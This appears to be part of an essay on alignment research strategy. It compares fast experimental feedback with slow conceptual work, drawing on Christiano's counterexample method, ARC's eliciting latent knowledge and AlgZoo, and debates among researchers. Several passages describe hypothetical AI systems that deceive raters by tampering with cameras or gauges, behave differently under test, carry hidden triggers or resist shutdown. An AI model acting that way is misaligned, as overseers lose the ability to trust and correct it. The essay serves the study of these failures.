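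Wentworth's rule is too strong in general. Google DeepMind's team checked reconstruction scores against practical tasks and found that the scores were misleading, so people can sometimes find out that they have misread a proxy. Wentworth partly allows for this, since he thinks fields do well when enough customers can recognise a fault. His rule is more plausible for the motives of a system that knows people are watching, because researchers have few independent ways to check them.

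Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI and another critic of the proposal, debated it with Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate*. He doubts that the proposal would make a superintelligence behave better on a sufficiently early try.

### Making iteration possible

Wentworth and Harms both ask whether iteration would work in a given situation. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) accepts Wentworth's argument but objects that he treats the situation as fixed, when people can make the world easier to iterate in.

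According to the post, nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligent AI, so every technical plan works on a stand-in. This includes purely theoretical plans, because theorists learned how the world works from a world without superintelligence. A theory can fit most observations and still be wrong. Newton's law of gravity fitted the orbits of most planets but not quite Mercury's, and astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain the difference before Einstein replaced the theory. The lack of valid feedback is therefore no reason in itself to prefer theory to experiment.

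The author's remedies aim to make each step into the unknown smaller, or to make lessons from earlier steps more likely to carry over. Developers would train only models slightly more capable than the last, ideally after they could show that the current one was adequately aligned and explain why. They would build theories with a record of successful predictions, measure continuously, and prepare defences to limit the damage from a failure.

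Taking smaller steps greatly reduces risk only if large leaps are disproportionately dangerous, or if people learn enough between steps to make the next one safer. Suppose that reaching some level of ability in one leap carries a 40% risk of disaster. If risk is proportional to the size of the step, ten equal steps carry 4% each, and the total risk is still about 34%. If risk grows with the square of the step size, each step carries 0.4%, and the total is about 4%. The author wants developers to wait as long as they need between models so that they can learn enough to make the next one safer.

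The author conceded that most of this requires much less political and economic competition over AI, and that finding a way to reduce that competition would be the highest-impact step. One commenter expected only modest improvements in governance, but thought there might be time to iterate if models' written reasoning remains a faithful enough record of their thinking. The commenter also suggested testing models in simulations of future situations. The author agreed this was valuable but worried that models are getting good at recognising simulations.

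### Choosing problems if the premises partly hold

In the example at the start of this section, research on the cases that iteration can handle can remove at most 3 points of risk, while research on the rest can remove up to 28. The choice of problem also depends on how much of that risk a project can remove. A project that halves the risk in the easy cases removes 1.5 points, so a project on the hard cases has to remove more than 5% of their risk to do better. If companies would have done four-fifths of the easy project anyway, it adds only 0.3 points of risk reduction, and the hard project needs to remove only about 1%.

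Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest against alignment projects that duplicate product development. It is much weaker against experiments on failures that customers wouldn't report, because some of those experiments are relevant to the hard cases. Problem A, stopping a model from behaving differently under test, is an example. Ordinary testing would tend to miss this behavior, but researchers can produce it in current models and see results quickly. A researcher who accepts most of Wentworth's reasoning could still choose Problem A because of its fast feedback.

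Problem B fits less well, since a planted secret is only a rough stand-in for real tampering. For problem C, defining an agent that accepts correction, the argument supports only the high ceiling. Wentworth's essay does not estimate how many of those 28 points a year of definitions and proofs could remove.

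## When slow conceptual work is the better bet

How much a year of definitions and proofs can achieve depends partly on whether researchers can tell when they have gone wrong. Sometimes they can find out that an idea fails on the same day they have it, without running an experiment.

### Checking an idea on paper

In the method described in the last section, Paul Christiano rejects any way of training an AI that could plausibly go badly wrong. When he finds a story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction, he changes the proposal or drops it. When he doesn't, he adds detail, because flaws are easier to find in a more precise proposal.

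His essay on the method works through three rounds. It starts with an AI that predicts what a set of cameras would show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to pick actions whose videos they will like. The essay then describes how this could fail. The AI may come to understand the world better than its raters do and find a way to take over the cameras that they wouldn't recognise from the video. A staged scene can look better than anything the AI could bring about in reality, so it quietly gathers resources and stages one.

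Christiano's next proposal gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters would miss. But the AI being rated has a picture of the world that includes events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer. That picture came from far more searching during training than the AI could do while answering a question. There seems to be no way to divide that search among the assistants, so they may know no more than the raters about the off-camera part of the plan.

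The third proposal, imitative generalization, searches for a model of the world that predicts the videos and that people can understand with help. In Christiano's counterexample, an AI models the world atom by atom and computes the camera data directly from the atoms. Any model that let people predict the videos would have to include all the atoms. Adding facts about people and objects would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search wouldn't favor including them.

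Christiano then found that this story was impossible, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains it. He rewrote the story with an AI whose concepts are coarser but still alien to people, and the proposal seemed to fail again. So researchers need to check the counterexamples too, and they can do that without running experiments.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, explains this method in its report on problem B, eliciting latent knowledge. In the power station example, the obvious proposal is to train a second program, called a reporter, to read the AI's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the pressure is normal. The operators train the reporter on cases where they know the answer and hope that it also answers honestly when they don't.

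The counterexample is a reporter that has learned to answer as the operators would after looking at the same gauges. It gets a perfect score in training because the operators are right in every training case. When the AI has altered the gauge, this reporter answers "normal", because the operators would believe that. An honest reporter would get the same training score, so more training data of the same kind can't separate the two. Any better proposal has to favour the honest reporter when the scores are equal.

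An experiment could easily have missed this, because researchers who tested the reporter on cases where they knew the answer would have seen excellent results whichever kind of reporter they had trained. Here the check on paper is quicker and more informative than the experiment.

### What paper checks miss

ARC accepts that by rejecting most algorithms on paper it may completely miss strategies that exploit some structure in realistic models.

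Attacking ideas on paper before building them can save years, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four out of 100 ideas would work in practice. Building and testing an idea takes three months, and attacking it on paper takes a week. The paper attack rules out 90% of the bad ideas, but also half of the good ones, because it counts failures that would never happen in a real model. A researcher who builds everything needs over six years, on average, to find each idea that works. One who attacks the ideas on paper first can check 50 in about a year, build the roughly six survivors in another year and a half, and expect to find one that works. But if every good idea relies on a regularity in real networks that worst-case analysis doesn't assume, the paper attack rules out all four, however fast it is.

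Judging a story also requires taste. One admiring reader of Christiano's essay noted that what counts as a plausible failure or a sufficiently precise algorithm is a judgement call. Christiano compares his approach to the early days of cryptography, when people told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and those stories later became formal definitions. But he admits that nobody can fully specify a story about the world the way theorists can exactly specify the graph that defeats an algorithm.

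Some questions need measurements. An argument might establish that a safe method is less efficient than an unsafe one by only a bounded factor, but it matters a great deal whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. Christiano expects applied work to far exceed theory eventually, even if the theory succeeds. He put his chance of finding a strategy for which he couldn't describe a plausible way for it to fail at 25–50%, and the chance that theory would produce no big insights at about 50%. He therefore wanted both kinds of work done in parallel.

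### Discoveries that nobody planned

Christiano's method has a definite target, but Richard Ngo defends slow work on research whose use nobody can foresee. In the comments on Google DeepMind's argument for pragmatic interpretability, Ngo objected to choosing research by its theory of change, the researcher's comparative advantage and whether it will be useful within about ten years. He thinks it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories.

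Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, which Ngo had called "marginalist". He concluded that anyone who thinks such work can succeed should lean towards it. He thought some of it could prevent a catastrophe, such as monitoring models' written reasoning and using AI to help people supervise AI. He accepted that people might not know in advance that such work had solved the problem.

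Ngo then said he regretted the word "marginalist" because it covered both work aimed mainly at political outcomes and engineering aimed at making models more aligned. He wants more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it works, lets people know so in advance. He does not think everyone will die without it. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%, which surprised Shah.

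Shah's surprise comes from how he thinks effort affects success. In a complicated situation, he expects the chance of success to follow a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x measures how favourable the situation is. A small improvement in x raises P by about P(1 − P) times the improvement. That factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only about 0.05 when P is 5%. Ordinary improvements are therefore worth five times as much to someone who thinks success is a coin toss as to someone who thinks it very unlikely. On this view, a moderate optimist such as Ngo should value engineering highly.

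Ngo can avoid this conclusion if people can't tell which changes are improvements. He said he was confused about whether evaluations, training on human feedback and almost all governance work were good, bad or neutral. About the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him were theoretical research on agents and mechanistic interpretability. Shah thought any part of the field, including the scientific part, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected engineering work to reduce the risk substantially overall.

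If harm and benefit would be equally large, a 10% chance of harm leaves 80% of the expected gain, and a 50% chance leaves none. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely harm is, and neither man offered much evidence.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for slow conceptual work because they come from a list of successes. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity also seems to have produced much of the AI progress that now worries people. Google DeepMind's team conceded that undirected science might yield the most important insights. But it thinks identifying great ideas is harder than persevering with them, and it expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it.

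Ngo's argument also doesn't imply that feedback should be slow, because a researcher without a theory of change can still get quick results. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, another online discussion, one participant suggests that a sense that something is promising, plus some feedback from reality, may be reason enough to pursue it. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic works much like this.

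### Early science and engineering

A critic of Raemon's essay on training people to think argued that feedback loops work best when people already know their goal, as engineers usually do. In early science, people may not yet know what they are aiming for. Darwin boarded the *Beagle* believing, like almost all naturalists at the time, that species were permanent. Scoring his hypotheses could not have led him to the idea that species change, because he wasn't yet considering it.

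The critic puts alignment at this stage because researchers have no precise, agreed definitions of intelligence, agency or deception. Demanding clear objectives could therefore do harm. Scientists at this stage may need to stay confused for years, with little to show anyone, and pressure to explain themselves leads them to replace the real question with the nearest one they can state formally. The critic thinks intense curiosity keeps people going through this period, and doubts that feedback exercises can train it.

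Raemon replied that people were already drifting towards machine-learning work with clear feedback, and that the essay was meant to find training for open-ended problems so that researchers could do more than choose a direction and hope for the best. Another commenter shared the critic's worry but offered Michael Faraday as a counterexample, because he had excellent feedback loops and was also extremely good at finding the next question.

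Darwin, too, tried to predict what rock formations would look like before he reached them, and the critic allows that this may have trained his eye. His example is therefore compatible with checking small guesses every day while leaving the large question vague. The example also leaves out the naturalists who stayed confused for 20 years and discovered nothing.

### An ambitious goal with a test

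Leo Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback, but doesn't think it has to give up ambitious goals to get it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he gives two reasons for wanting to understand neural networks completely. The first is that behaviour alone may not distinguish an honest model from a scheming one. He compares relying on behaviour to debugging with print statements, which give a few bits of information at a time, when a debugger would expose many wrong assumptions at once. The second is that understanding should carry over better to future systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it.

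Gao's project is slow because its goal is distant, but it involves many experiments. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything that a given task didn't need. A 2022 study of an existing model explained one simple behaviour with over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao writes that the new method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand the result in a day.

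The comparison favors the new method because the team built its models to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. He doesn't expect it to scale to the largest ones, but hopes researchers could learn from an interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also thinks researchers have little incentive to publish results that pass stricter tests, because these may look no more impressive than older results that passed weak ones.

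One critic in the comments thought the goal was unattainable. They argued that an AI contains too much detail about the world for any person to hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The critic saw little difference between pragmatic interpretability and the smaller goal of getting more reliable answers than other methods give. But they wanted most of this work to continue, partly because much of it may still apply if people change how they build AI.

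ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, provides a concrete example for this argument. It is a collection of tiny networks for simple tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has failed to reach that level of understanding for the next one it studied closely, which has 432.

ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of how well it performs, derived from the weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The smallest example in its walkthrough has ten parameters. The network receives two numbers and has to identify the position of the smaller one. The difference between its two outputs has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, and the positive coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall into. In four regions the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other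 two they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network errs only when the inputs are almost equal. The predicted error rate is

1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

which is very close to the measured one. Finding such a rate by testing random inputs would take tens of thousands of trials.

For full understanding, ARC sets a stricter standard called surprise accounting, which counts how many bits of coincidence remain in the explanation:

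| Step in the explanation | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC finds that plausible here. Checking every region doesn't work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

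The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number up to the previous step. ARC could also build a 22-neuron network by hand that scores 99%, but that doesn't explain how the trained network finds its answers.

Its open challenge is to estimate the trained network's accuracy from the weights as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Testing 1,000 random inputs typically gives the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points, so a vague description of the mechanism won't be enough. Two readers attempted the challenge online, and each worked out part of what the network does. One of them received a reply asking for the missing step, which was to deduce the patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the network's activity. That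 is rich feedback because it distinguishes a good description from an explanation and identifies what is missing.

ARC calls understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. Failure to understand a 432-parameter network is therefore strong evidence that full understanding of a model with billions of parameters is far off, but success would be much weaker evidence that it is near.

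### A long programme with short problems

ARC hopes to use such estimates to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic, without the huge number of test runs needed to see a rare failure.

One ARC researcher, speaking for himself, describes a research programme in which some parts have fast feedback and others have none. ARC already has a method that, averaged over random weights, estimates a simple network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. Each new type of network raises a similar problem with a clear test, and ARC can hand some of these problems to academics in other fields. But ARC also hopes to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, and nobody has turned that hope into a precise conjecture. ARC also won't be able to test its ideas about what to align a model to for years.

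Another uncertain part concerns trained networks, which have structure that random ones lack. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag". Naming this warning sign in advance gives a slow programme some of the protection that a faster one gets from quick results.

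### What happens to patient research

Some of the best evidence on patient funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Hughes institute tolerates early failure and gives its scientists great freedom to change direction. The NIH grants had short review cycles, predefined deliverables and little tolerance for failure.

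The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also produced more papers that did worse than their own weakest earlier work, which suggests they were taking more risks. The economists adjusted for the scientists' earlier records, but the institute chooses people it expects to do well, so how it chooses them may explain some of the difference.

The study is good evidence for longer grants but only indirect evidence for work without quick feedback, because biologists with long-term funding still ran experiments all the time, and citations eventually showed which of their risky projects had succeeded. Alignment theorists may get neither kind of correction.

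MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the closest example in alignment. It had worked on the theory of safe AI for many years and began a new set of research directions in 2017. In December 2020 it reported that these had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

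One failed slow conceptual programme is weak evidence about how often such programmes succeed. If they succeed one time in ten, 90% fail, and if they succeed one time in a hundred, 99% fail. A single failure therefore favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1, and ten independent failures would favour it by about 2.6 to 1.

The case also doesn't cleanly test theoretical work, because the 2017 directions included some engineering. MIRI published little about them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the ideas were wrong or unfinished. The case is better evidence of how long such work can take to judge, since MIRI's leaders needed about three years to reach their verdict even with full access to it. Ngo disagrees with Yudkowsky's view that fundamental progress is now implausible. He thinks the older generation at least knew what it was giving up, and he worries that younger researchers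 will abandon the goal of fundamental progress before they understand it.

### Conditions that favour slow work

Slow conceptual work looks best when a failure can't yet appear in real systems and nobody can deliberately create a realistic imitation of it, because experiments then have nothing to measure. If current models already show the failure, as with flattery or cheating on coding tasks, experiments should usually come before theory.

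The validity of the available proxies matters for the same reason. By the earlier best-of-n calculation, a proxy whose scores are unrelated to true quality is useless, however quickly it can be measured. A modest correlation can justify fast work if people keep checking the proxy against other tests. But a poor proxy alone doesn't justify choosing theory, because the theorist may be guessing too.

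When two problems are otherwise similar, the less crowded one can be the better choice. This favours the slow problem more now that AI agents can do much of the scored work. The advantage disappears if the slow problem is uncrowded because many able people have tried it and left for good reasons.

Theory is unusually valuable when one argument could rule out a whole class of approaches. If 20 people each plan to spend two years on versions of the same idea, a sound argument against it that takes six months to find saves almost 40 years of work. Theory doesn't have this advantage when each approach would fail for its own reasons, because someone then has to try them separately.

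ARC's researcher gives an example from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, standard analysis of the finished model would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. The argument applies to a whole family of tools, but only in the worst case, and it doesn't establish that ordinary training scrambles a model this way.

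Nate Soares, of MIRI, makes a broader but less well-supported argument. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't, and he asks whether various research plans would still work after it. Against the reporter in problem B, he argues that the AI might gain its new abilities outside training, much as people gained technological knowledge through culture instead of genes. The reporter might also become unable to read the AI's concepts just when they became dangerous. If he is right, a few pages of argument are enough to rule out years of work, but the argument depends on a sudden jump that he can't demonstrate. He also warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans.

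Slow conceptual work nearly requires internal checks, such as proofs, counterexamples, special cases with known answers, and small networks whose accuracy an explanation must predict. A theorist without any gets neither results nor warnings of mistakes, and would do better to look for a check first or move to a problem with faster feedback.

The work also has to be finished in time to be useful. If the decisive moment for AI safety has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a three-year project has a 73% chance of being ready for it and a ten-year project has a 35% chance. The ten-year project is then the better choice only if its results would be about twice as valuable. If the chance is 20% a year, they must be nearly five times as valuable. Google DeepMind's team particularly values work that becomes useful within two to five years, partly because it considers AGI in that period fairly likely.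 But AI could shorten slow projects. Carlsmith hopes that researchers can automate the kinds of alignment research that are easy to check, then use the results to automate conceptual work safely.

### The three problems again

The table applies these conditions to the three running examples. The entries are judgements.

| Condition | A. Behaviour under test | B. Hidden knowledge | C. Accepting correction |
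|---|---|---|---|
| Failure absent from present systems | No | Mostly, apart from planted secrets | Partly: some models resist shutdown |
| Proxies have low validity | Uncertain | Probably | Yes, for the general definition |
| Few people work on it | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| One argument could rule out many approaches | For tests of behaviour alone | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on paper | Useful but limited | Counterexamples to training methods | Proofs and counterexamples, but no check on the final definition |
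| Time to a useful result | Months | Months for a counterexample, years for a solution | Years |

Experiments suit Problem A because researchers can produce the behaviour in current models, change something and see what happens. A little conceptual work still helps to direct the experiments. For example, a model could misbehave only after seeing the solution to a maths problem that nobody has solved. No tester could supply that trigger, so the model would pass every test of its behaviour. This argument takes a few minutes to work out and gives researchers a reason to study the model's internal activity as well as its answers.

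For problem B, it makes sense to start on paper. The obvious training method fails because the reporter can learn to imitate the operators, and a simple experiment would not have revealed this. Once a proposal has survived serious attempts to break it, researchers can use planted secrets to test whether it works at all and measure the resources it requires. One person could do both within a year. A paper check takes days, so they should try many proposals on paper before building any.

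The case for slow work is strongest for Problem C, because more shutdown experiments on today's models would provide little evidence about whether a definition is right. ARC's researcher considers the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda, and lists an AI that defers to the user's future self as one candidate. He adds that few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on the question productively. Someone with the right background could start by trying to break the published definitions, which gives an answer in weeks. MIRI's experience is a reason to decide beforehand when to stop, such as after a year without either a better definition or a general reason why the existing ones fail.
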